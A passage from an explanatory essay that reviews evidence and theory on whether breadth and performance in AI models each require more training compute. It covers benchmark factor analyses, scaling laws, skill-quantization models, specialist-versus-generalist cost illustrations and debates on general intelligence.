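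Ho and colleagues used one number per model for simplicity and to see how well it would work, though they did not think it fully captures what a model can do. On tests with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for 81% of the variation on average, and some of its errors followed a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended the other way. One number therefore works well for ranking models, but it leaves out differences that seem to come from what developers chose to work on.

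### Holding size and date constant

If test scores were correlated only because they all depend on compute, the correlations would vanish among models with equal compute. In the example with five tests, the first component's share would fall from 84% to 20%. This is hard to check cleanly because developers of leading models rarely publish their compute, so researchers have mostly used parameter count or release date instead.

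Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied the scores of 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The scores covered 19 kinds of question from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled items. For each kind of question, Kearns predicted a model's score from its number of parameters and subtracted the prediction from the actual score, then correlated the remainders between kinds of question. Krakauer and Zhu did much the same using release date instead of number of parameters.

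| Study | Held constant | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns | Parameters | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Krakauer | Release date | Average correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of what the tests have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |

In all three studies the general factor shrinks but remains large, so size or date accounts for only part of it. The rest could reflect a deep ability or another shared cause. For example, a company with good data and skilled staff will probably build models that do well on every test, whatever their size. Parameter count is also a poor stand-in for compute.

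Kearns drew a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. An ordinary factor analysis of the 19 scores produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects the abilities, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. These seemed to represent simple parsing and counting, commonsense reasoning, and keeping track of many steps.

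But besides adding size, Kearns's new model converted the percentage scores to log-odds, with an allowance for lucky guesses. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into 41%, 37% and 14%, so the conversion seems to have caused the split. In the version that includes size, all three factors still rise with size. The thesis therefore only partly separates scale from ability. It establishes that size contributes to the correlations, but not that distinct abilities underlie them.

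A standard statistical rule, which keeps only components larger than those in random data, found just one factor. But when Zhu hid one test at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, three factors gave slightly better predictions than one. On the four tests of paid professional work and similar tasks, using three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037, on a scale where always guessing the mean gives an error of about 1. This small gain reversed when Zhu used decision trees to make the predictions, though these were less accurate overall. The gain still suggests that the scores contain some information about particular skills that a single number leaves out.

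Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard Kearns used. They compared six structures, including a single general factor, a separate unrelated factor for each test, and a general factor combined with a specific one for each test. They then tested how well each structure could tell right answers from wrong ones in data it had not used. A general factor alone gave a right answer a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one 90% of the time. The combined structure did so 95% of the time and had the lowest average error. The unrelated factors came very close, which is unsurprising because the best guide to whether a model will solve a maths problem is how it did on other maths problems.

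Hardy and colleagues also found that the general factor rises very consistently with model size across designs and developers. The specific factors are less uniform. Some tests depend much more on size than others, and as models grow, they can improve on one test while getting worse on another. These results are consistent with larger models gaining something broad while post-training raises or lowers particular skills.

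All these adjustments hold compute constant, which can remove the general ability a researcher is trying to detect. If more compute gives a model one ability that raises every score, subtracting the effect of compute also subtracts most of that ability. The result would look the same if more compute instead produced many separate skills. Better compute figures would make the estimates more accurate but would not show which explanation is right.

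### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose while developers all followed the same approach and fell once they began to specialise. The evidence comes from splitting models by release date and repeating the analysis on four tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
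| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The last figure is nearly worthless as evidence, because random, unrelated scores for four models on four tests would give the first component a share of roughly 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that nobody can test the last period's result statistically, and bases the argument on the two earlier periods. Between those two periods, the first component's share on a set of five tests fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period.

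The drop may be real, but two groups of seven models can easily differ by that much depending on which models are chosen. High scores could also explain the drop. By 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these tests, so the remaining differences were small and owed more to luck, which weakens correlations. When Krakauer pooled all the models on the four tests, adding them in order of release, the share stayed above 90% throughout, and a second factor never passed the statistical test.

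Krakauer also looked for trade-offs between skills by subtracting the first component from the scores on five tests. The remaining scores were negatively correlated in 7 of the 10 pairs of tests, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concluded that knowledge trades off against coding, and arithmetic against harder mathematics. If that were right, it would be direct evidence that skills interfere with each other.

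Subtracting the first component produces most of this result. That component gives the five tests nearly equal weight, so once it is gone, each model's five leftover scores must add up to almost zero, and a model above zero on some tests must be below zero on others. For five quantities with equal spread that always sum to zero, the average correlation is exactly −1/4, so Krakauer's −0.24 is about what we would expect without any trade-off. The pattern among the pairs may still mean something, since competition mathematics and graduate science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming.

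### Gaps that a general factor cannot detect

A general factor describes the differences between models, so it can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests, and the test drops out of the analysis. Comparing models with people reveals such weaknesses.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the standard at the range and level of skill of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of ten points:

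| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled in two and a half years, but the gains were uneven. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing account for 19 of the 30 extra points, while three abilities did not improve. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it retains nothing from a conversation once the text is gone, and a larger training run alone would not change that.

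The total depends on weighting all ten abilities equally. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with no lasting memory loses only ten points out of a hundred, although this would severely limit it in most jobs. Some systems compensate by using very long inputs or looking up stored notes, and test designers have to decide whether that counts.

More recent results are uneven too. In September 2026 an extension of Epoch AI's index gave each model four scores instead of one, and put several groups of people on the same scales. The scores roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks on a computer, and older question-answering tests. Models had outscored every human group on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles they were probably above the average person but below experts.

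Most people solve nearly all the easier abstract puzzles but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many models do the reverse. A single scale of ability can't reproduce this pattern, because it would require the same test to be harder for both groups.

The exact positions on the four axes are less certain, because only 6% of the possible scores existed. The calculation produced a single set of axes only with added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed some of the human groups differently, though the best models in those runs were still below the average person on puzzles.

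Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on similar puzzles, where the test-taker has to find the missing picture in a three-by-three grid. The models' scores hardly correlated with their averages on eleven standard tests (0.09). With only ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that the usual tests leave something out. The comparison with people is more informative, because people found the picture version much easier than an equivalent text version (about 81% right against 44%), while models generally did better on text.

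### Separating evenness from level

Hernández-Orallo described two agents with the same average score, one that performed evenly across tasks and one that failed a single task completely. An average can't measure breadth because it doesn't show this difference. The variation in an agent's scores isn't enough to measure breadth either, because any agent does better on easy tasks than on hard ones. Hernández-Orallo therefore proposed looking at how success falls as tasks get harder.

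Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent can do. Its capability is the area under this curve. Its generality depends on how the area is distributed:

- capability: ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh
- spread: z = √(2m − ψ²), where m = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh
- generality: 1 / z

An agent that does every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond has a capability of 10. Since m is 50, the spread is √(100 − 100), or zero, and generality is infinite. A second agent that does half of the tasks at every difficulty up to 20 also has a capability of 10, but m is 100, so the spread is √(200 − 100), or 10, and generality is only 0.1. The two agents are equally capable overall, but the second is less general because it fails half of even the easiest tasks.

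An agent can also become more capable without becoming less general. If the first agent's limit moves from 10 to 14, its capability rises to 14 and its spread stays at zero. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) build *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* around the idea that no agent with limited resources can succeed at everything, so generality has to mean succeeding at all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty.

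The measure would help researchers test the claim that breadth takes compute, by checking whether models with more compute become more even or only reach harder tasks. But it needs an agreed scale of difficulty, which is hard to find, as the picture puzzles show. A model would fail many "easy" puzzles and look uneven on a scale based on what people find hard, while people would look uneven on one based on what models find hard. Hernández-Orallo suggests measuring difficulty by the resources a task requires, which favours neither group but is hard to work out for most real tasks.

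The measure also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. If half of all tasks were coding tasks, a model that did every coding task up to difficulty 20 and nothing else would score 0.1, the same as an agent that did a random half of all tasks up to that difficulty. A researcher would still need a profile like the one in *A Definition of AGI* to tell them apart.

### Free breadth or bought breadth

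The Epoch AI article on "Claudiness" describes two worlds that would produce much the same test scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but the scores still rise together because customers want many abilities and developers work on all of them.

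C(B, q) is the least compute needed to reach breadth B at standard q. It hardly rises with B in the deep world, where whatever improves a model's mathematics also improves its coding. In the contingent world, developers must spend compute on each skill separately, so C(B, q) rises with every skill they add.

Some AI systems have been narrow and others more general. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict web text overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

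The article's title refers to the largest pattern left in the scores after the general component is removed. Models score high on this pattern if they are relatively good at working as agents on a computer and relatively weak at video and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics without a similar investment there. Epoch AI treats this as only weak evidence for the contingent world, because the pattern is barely larger than random data would produce.

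The difference has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with separate indices for the two subjects. Most generations of Claude have done better in software engineering than their general score would predict. They used to do worse in mathematics, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within one point of their general score. Anthropic may have trained them harder on mathematics, or mathematics may have improved along with everything else, and these explanations support opposite answers to whether test scores reflect one general ability. The subject indices also can't show whether coding has advanced faster than mathematics across the field, because each is scaled to match the general index, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*.

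Developers spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries, which suggests that general ability alone doesn't provide every skill. But training in each environment may also help with tasks outside its industry, in which case the spending also improves general ability.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks to see whether the scores still follow the general component. Outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Tests that the best models fail also attract the most attention, which would make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

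The evidence makes both extreme versions unlikely. If ability were entirely deep, Claude would not have a lasting profile of its own, and the skills that lag behind would be more alike in models and people. If it were entirely contingent, training on web text would not have improved so many language tasks at once. Most of the range between the extremes is still open, because nearly every model in these studies had broad training from a developer working on many skills at once. The scores show what those models can do, but not how much compute each developer would have saved by leaving a skill out. Measuring that would require training models that differ in one skill and comparing them on the rest.

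## Why breadth and performance should each cost compute

There are theoretical reasons to expect both better performance and greater breadth to require more compute. Scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's error to its size and training, provide the reason for performance. The reason for breadth depends on how much different kinds of task have in common, which is much harder to measure.

### The price of a lower error

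Researchers measure a language model's error by its loss. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct token. An average loss of 2 means the correct token typically got a probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 400 networks, most of them with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters:

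loss = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network with unlimited training text, because nobody can predict every word someone else will write. The rest is the reducible loss, one part of which shrinks as the network grows and the other as it is trained on more text.

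Compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between size and text. With the best division, both parts of the reducible loss fall in step. Cutting both by a factor f takes f^(1/α) times as many parameters and f^(1/β) times as many tokens, so it takes f^(1/α + 1/β) times as much compute. In other words:

reducible loss ∝ 1 / compute^γ, where γ = αβ / (α + β)

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's training runs from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original calculation had stopped before it reached the best fit. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, derive the exponents from theory instead. The three versions give similar prices for a lower error:

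| Version | α | β | γ | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann's original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 64 times |

With a round value of 0.15 for γ, each halving of the reducible loss takes about 100 times as much compute. A tenfold increase in compute removes only 29% of that loss.

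Chinchilla, the language model that Hoffmann's group trained to test its results, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. By the corrected formula, its loss is 1.97, of which 0.16 is reducible. Training a network seven times as large on seven times as much text would halve the reducible part, but it would take 49 times the compute, about 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The total loss would fall only to 1.90, and the typical probability assigned to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 15.0%.

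The gain looks much larger on a test. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope at which 49 times more compute raises a model's MMLU-Pro score from 50% to about 79%, though the slope seems to be lower for large models. Claim 3, that better performance takes more compute at fixed breadth, holds on either measure, but how much more it takes depends on the measure.

The formula also assumes a fresh supply of text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained networks repeatedly on the same 100 to 400 million tokens. Having less text raised the loss of larger networks more than that of smaller ones, whereas the formula predicts the same increase for both. Developers who run short of text will therefore need more compute for each improvement than the formula suggests. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) adds that the formula often fits worse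 than alternatives and lacks theoretical support. These objections concern the formula's exact shape, and returns still diminish under every alternative.

### Skills from common to rare

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for why the loss might follow a power law. It treats ability as many separate skills, called quanta, such as recalling one fact or continuing a sequence of numbers. In this model, a network either has a skill or lacks it, and acquiring it reduces the network's error wherever predicting the text requires it.

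Some skills are useful all the time and others hardly ever. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequencies follow a power law, much as word frequencies do:

share of examples that call for skill k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

Here k is the skill's rank, from the most common to the rarest. A network learns the skills in that order because learning a more common skill reduces the loss more. After it has learned the first n skills, it still does badly on examples that require rarer ones. The sum of 1 / k^(α+1) over all ranks above n is roughly proportional to 1 / n^α. The reducible loss therefore falls smoothly as a power of n, even though the network acquires each skill all at once.

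Two further assumptions turn this into a cost. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, then N has to grow in proportion to n. If a network must also meet a skill a fixed number of times before it learns it, then D depends on the rarest skill on the list, and has to grow as n^(α+1). Michaud and colleagues derive these two requirements separately, and multiplying them gives the training compute:

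compute ∝ n × n^(α+1) = n^(α+2)

With α = 0.4, the list looks like this:

| Skills learned (n) | The rarest of them comes up once in | Examples that call for a skill not yet learned | Compute, relative to one skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 examples | 68% | 1 |
| 10 | 78 examples | 31% | 250 |
| 100 | 2,000 examples | 13% | 63,000 |
| 1,000 | 49,000 examples | 5% | 16 million |

Adding the hundredth skill takes about 25 times as much extra compute as adding the tenth. Training requires far more text to include enough examples of the new skill, and all of that text passes through a network that has grown to hold the earlier skills.

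Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network received 100 binary digits and had to determine whether the sum of three digits specific to that subtask was odd or even. The subtasks varied in frequency as the theory requires, with α = 0.4. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order from most to least common. They learned each one quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly along the predicted curves.

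The evidence from real language was much weaker. When Michaud and colleagues followed individual tokens across language models of increasing size, the loss on most of them improved gradually rather than in one jump. They suggest that many skills contribute to each prediction, but concede that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. They also grouped 10,000 of a small model's predictions by which parameters each depended on. Many groups had a clear theme, and group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would also fit quite different ones.

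The theory can also be checked against published scaling laws, because it predicts that the exponent for data, β, equals α / (α + 1), where α is the exponent for parameters. The α that Besiroglu and colleagues found implies a β of 0.26, but they measured 0.37, so networks improve faster with extra text than the theory predicts. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), from a group that includes Michaud, reports the same discrepancy and compares a "domino" model, which predicts equal exponents for parameters and data. If the exponents were equal, text would have to grow only in proportion to the number of skills, n, and compute would grow as n² instead of n^(α+2). Each further skill would still require more compute than the one before, but the increase would be less steep.

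A more serious problem is that skills may depend on one another. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists several rival accounts of the order in which networks learn. In one, broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If that account is right, a developer who wanted only that skill would still need some of the broad training, so leaving out the rest would save less compute than the table suggests.

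Liu and Gore argue instead that the exponents come from general features of how language models work, whatever the mix of skills in the text. As a model becomes more confident in its predictions, training makes smaller corrections, so learning slows predictably. A model also stores more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so they interfere with one another, and wider layers reduce this interference. Successive layers make similar small corrections whose errors average out, so adding layers helps in proportion to their number. Combining these effects gives the exponent of 1/6 in the table of scaling laws. A few months earlier, *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) had noted that nobody seemed to have derived the law for compute.

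Liu and Gore's formula fits three families of language models, but these cover a limited range of sizes, and Liu and Gore call for more tests. If they are right, better performance still requires more compute, but the shape of the scaling law is no longer evidence that the extra compute goes to learning rare skills one by one.

Even if Michaud and colleagues are right, their theory only partly supports Cannell's claim that breadth and performance are "independently expensive", because it uses a single quantity, n, for both. A network with a lower average loss has learned more of the list. To separate breadth from performance, we need to divide the list into domains, such as medicine and law, and ask how much compute it takes to add a domain while keeping performance in each the same.

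### An illustration with ten domains

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers are made up. Suppose that reaching a given standard in one domain takes a network with n parameters and d tokens of text. The training compute is

c = 6 × n × d

With 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, c is 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

Now a developer wants to cover m domains that have nothing in common. One option is to train m separate specialists, at a total cost of m × c. The other is to train one dense network on everything. It needs m × n parameters to hold all the knowledge, and it has to read m × d tokens. Since every token passes through every parameter, the cost is

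6 × (m × n) × (m × d) = m² × c

For ten domains, the specialists use 10c of compute in total and the dense network uses 100c. Nine tenths of the dense network's compute goes into passing text through parameters for other domains, such as medical text through parameters that hold law. A brain largely avoids this waste because an idle synapse performs no operations, although large brains have their own wiring overhead.

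Real domains do have things in common. A medical network and a legal one both need English grammar, arithmetic and a good deal of general knowledge. Let s be the fraction of each domain's parameters and text that is common to all the domains. The dense network learns the common part once and the remaining fraction, 1 − s, separately for each domain, so its cost is

(s + m × (1 − s))² × c

The separate specialists still cost m × c, because each has to learn the common part for itself. For ten domains the costs are:

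| Fraction in common (s) | Ten separate specialists | One dense network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10c | 100c |
| 0.5 | 10c | 30c |
| 0.76 | 10c | 10c |
| 0.9 | 10c | 3.6c |
| 1 | 10c | c |

The two options use the same compute when s = √m / (√m + 1), which is 0.59 for two domains, 0.76 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. So the more domains a dense network covers, the more those domains must have in common for the dense network to use less compute than the other option.

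Claim 2 holds in this model for any s below 1, because each added domain brings something new to learn. Claim 4 requires specialists to use less compute, and whether they do depends on s. When s is between 0 and 1, a compromise uses less compute than either option. In this compromise, a network sends each token only through the common parameters and those of the token's own domain, which is roughly the idea behind a mixture of experts.

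Even if most text in any domain consists of ordinary language, s can be low, because it is a fraction of what a network has to learn, not of the text that the learning applies to. Suppose a domain has the 1,000 most common skills in the earlier table and shares only the first 100 with other domains. Those 100 are enough for about nine in ten of the examples that the domain's skills cover, but they take up only a tenth of the parameters, so a dense network for ten such domains would need far more compute than ten specialists.

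The model also assumes that domains neither help nor hurt each other apart from what they share, but measurements show both transfer and interference. It leaves out the compute needed to decide which specialist should handle a question, and it doesn't cover questions that involve two domains at once.

### Two arguments for splitting the work

The software developer Colin Percival made a similar calculation in *Generalist AI doesn't scale* (2024). A model with N parameters needs a number of inputs roughly proportional to N, since with fewer it would memorise them instead of finding general patterns. Processing each input also takes compute proportional to N, so training takes about N² in total. If the model is split into k specialists, each with N/k parameters and N/k inputs, training each one takes about (N/k)², and training all of them takes about N²/k.

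This is the illustration with s = 0. Hoffmann's results support the N² part, because the best amount of training text grows about in proportion to network size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under three ways of counting Chinchilla's parameters. The other half of the argument is weaker. Percival concedes that the split loses something, but the only example is that nobody would get modern art depicting polypeptides. A medical specialist trained only on its share of the inputs would also have to learn English from that share. With ten specialists, Percival's compute saving shrinks from a factor of ten to nothing as s rises from 0 to 0.76.

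*Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason to split a network, which applies even within one task. Suppose a machine has five dials with ten settings each, and its output is the sum of one effect from each dial. A network that treats the dials as a single input has to handle 100,000 combinations, while five modules that each take one dial as input have to handle only 50 settings in total. In the paper's mathematical model, the number of examples an undivided network needs grows exponentially with the number of independent inputs, but it need not grow at all for a network whose modules match the structure of the task.

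Boopathy and colleagues tested this on sums of sine waves and on images that each joined several small photographs, where the network had to name the object in every photograph. On the sine waves, an undivided network did better than a modular one that started from random values. The modular network beat the undivided one when they first used the training data to work out which part of the input each module should handle. On a harder version of the sine-wave task with five modules, the error was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the plain modular one and 0.39 with their method.

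Even then, the number of examples still grew with the number of inputs, which they attributed to the difficulty of training modular networks. Their analysis also assumes that the answer is a sum of the modules' outputs, which is true of few everyday tasks. It counts examples rather than compute, though a network that needs fewer examples will usually also need less compute. The most useful finding for claim 4 is that specialist parts save resources only when their boundaries match those of the task.

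### What no-free-lunch theorems prove

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make the broadest case for specialists. They want researchers to give up general intelligence as a goal and aim for systems that can quickly learn to surpass humans at any useful task. They argue that a system with limited resources will do better on a few tasks if it doesn't have to use capacity on unrelated ones. They doubt that one AI will ever be the best at both predicting protein structures and folding laundry.

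Part of their support comes from "no free lunch" theorems, a family of results from the 1990s. David Wolpert proved one of the best known in 1996. As an example, suppose a learner has seen some labelled photographs and must label a new one as a cat or a dog. For every possible set of labels in which the new photograph is a cat, another set agrees on all the photographs seen so far but makes the new one a dog. If all sets of labels are equally likely, any guess is right half the time. Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method therefore scores 50% on examples it hasn't seen. A related theorem shows that every learner does badly on some task that another learner does perfectly.

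These theorems prove that a learner needs assumptions that suit its problems, but not that it needs different assumptions for medicine and for law. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all of the equally likely sets of labels are random noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Real data have patterns, and a short program can often reproduce much of the data. A learner that favors simple patterns can therefore do well in many fields.

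Goldblum and colleagues give some evidence that neural networks have this preference. They rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The tables had none of a photograph's spatial structure, but the networks still learned patterns that provably carried over to new cases. Even untrained language models with random parameters favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones. They add that a single design, the transformer, has replaced many methods built for particular tasks.

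Two transformers, one trained on proteins and the other on laundry, would share a design and its built-in assumptions, but they would still be separate networks with no parameters in common. The theorems also don't cover compute, so whether one network could learn both tasks with less compute than two remains an open question.

Some of Goldfeder and colleagues' arguments don't need the theorems. They cite interference between tasks, and they cite AlphaFold, which set a new standard of accuracy in predicting the shapes of proteins by training on that one problem. AlphaFold shows how well a specialist can perform, but without a generalist trained on the same data with the same compute, we can't tell how much accuracy would have been lost by training more broadly. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves nothing for each. That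 rules out a system that is good at everything, but a developer who wants a hundred useful skills has a finite list, and some of the energy used on one skill will help with others.

They allow one exception, that a broad system might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. With that exception, their position is close to Cannell's. They and Cannell both expect the best broad system to contain specialists, but they still disagree about whether anyone should build such a system.

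### General and universal intelligence

The paper followed a public argument. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes both sides. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that with enough time, memory and data, the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, and that human brains and large AI models come close to that.

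Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have too little time and memory to handle more than a tiny part of all possible problems. Their favourite example is chess, where Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human player ever, loses to programs that run on an ordinary computer. By their standard, Carlsen is bad at chess. Hassabis finds it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess and build airliners.

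Much of this disagreement is about which tasks to count and what standard to set. B(q) is the number of kinds of task on which a system reaches standard q. Human breadth is close to zero if the list includes every computable problem and q is the best that any machine can do, but very large if the list contains what people find useful and q is the level of a competent adult. LeCun and Hassabis could therefore agree on B(q) at every standard and still disagree about what "general" means.

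Neither argument settles how much compute breadth requires. A system that can learn anything "given enough time and memory" might need an enormous amount of both for each new subject. Humans fail at most conceivable problems, but that doesn't tell us whether learning medicine and law together takes less compute than learning them separately. The two researchers also disagree less about current AI than their exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that a month later in Davos, Hassabis called today's systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, though The Decoder has since reported that he thinks it possible within five years.

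An older theorem, which Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), gives a firmer link between breadth and the resources a system needs. Legg considered endless sequences of zeros and ones that a computer program can generate, and defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest program that generates it. A predictor is also a program. It takes the sequence so far and guesses the next digit, and it has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

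Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, one can write a program that repeatedly runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of the digit it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of the resulting sequence wrong, so it can't learn that sequence. The program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have a complexity above n, and so the predictor must have a complexity of at least about n.

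In this sense greater breadth requires a longer program, but the theorem gives no lower limit on training compute, because Legg allowed the predictor unlimited compute and data. The theorem also requires success on every sequence up to the complexity limit, including ones constructed only to defeat the predictor. Legg showed that a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a very long random string that repeats forever. What a predictor learns from the sequence doesn't count towards its complexity, just as a person's education isn't part of their genome. A short learning program could therefore still become very broad in a world with enough regular patterns.

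### The case for a simple core

Steven Byrnes, who also criticised Cotra's lifetime anchor, thinks such a program exists. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that developers compensate with huge amounts of compute and engineering. Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units, within a brain whose whole design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Brains of that same design later produced farming, science and spacecraft, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

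Byrnes concludes that a future kind of AI could reach human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. The supporting numbers come from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), which estimates that at most 10¹⁴ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and counts each as one FLOP. That rate is close to the speed of a high-end gaming graphics card. Over the 20 or so years it takes to raise a competent engineer, it adds up to roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP. This is a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, so a thousandfold reduction requires the brain to do far less useful computing than this upper estimate allows. Byrnes thinks it probably does, because a sensible program could skip the details of how nerve cells work.

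Cannell read a draft and disagreed about memory. Cannell argued that if a brain's knowledge is as compressible as Byrnes believes, compressing it would increase the compute needed to use it, and training would take about 1,000 graphics cards rather than one. Byrnes wasn't persuaded but lowered the probabilities a little. After a reader mentioned people who had reportedly memorised thousands of books, Byrnes also raised the estimate of what a brain stores from 10 to 100 gigabytes. Byrnes's main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain several orders of magnitude of compute, and use brute force instead.

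The cortex is good evidence that a compact design can learn many things. It is weaker evidence about how much compute that takes, partly because nobody knows how the design works. Training a person also takes about 20 times as much compute as a year of that person's work, while one estimate put the same ratio for language models at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for this difference, which is one of the largest between brains and current AI. The argument also depends on language models lacking the core. Byrnes expects that they will never carry out projects such as founding and running a large company on their own. They haven't yet done so, but the time horizons METR measures have grown very quickly since Byrnes wrote.

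If Byrnes is right about the core, the least compute needed for a given breadth and standard would be far lower than current models suggest, but it could still rise with breadth. Byrnes describes humanity as 8 billion copies of one brain design, any of which can learn industrial design. Each copy still needs years to learn its trade, and a surgeon who wants to become an engineer needs several more. Humanity covers many trades mostly by dividing them among people, which is closer to the separate specialists in the cost model than to one network that learns everything.

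## Generalists and specialists compared in training experiments

The result of comparing one network trained on many tasks with networks trained on one task each depends heavily on what researchers hold fixed. If the generalist and each specialist train on the same total amount of data, the generalist gets less data for each task and will usually do worse. If they get the same amount of data for each task, the generalist trains on more data in total and so uses more compute. Researchers can also fix the standard and measure how much compute each approach needs to reach it, which comes closest to measuring C(B, q), the least compute for breadth B at standard q.

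### Languages

Languages suit these experiments because there are hundreds of them and the task of predicting text is the same in each. In 2020 Alexis Conneau and colleagues trained networks of the same size on between 7 and 100 languages, then tested how well they could judge whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. For languages with little text, accuracy rose with the first few additions but fell with later ones. Conneau's group called this decline the "curse of multilinguality" and found that it was smaller in larger networks.

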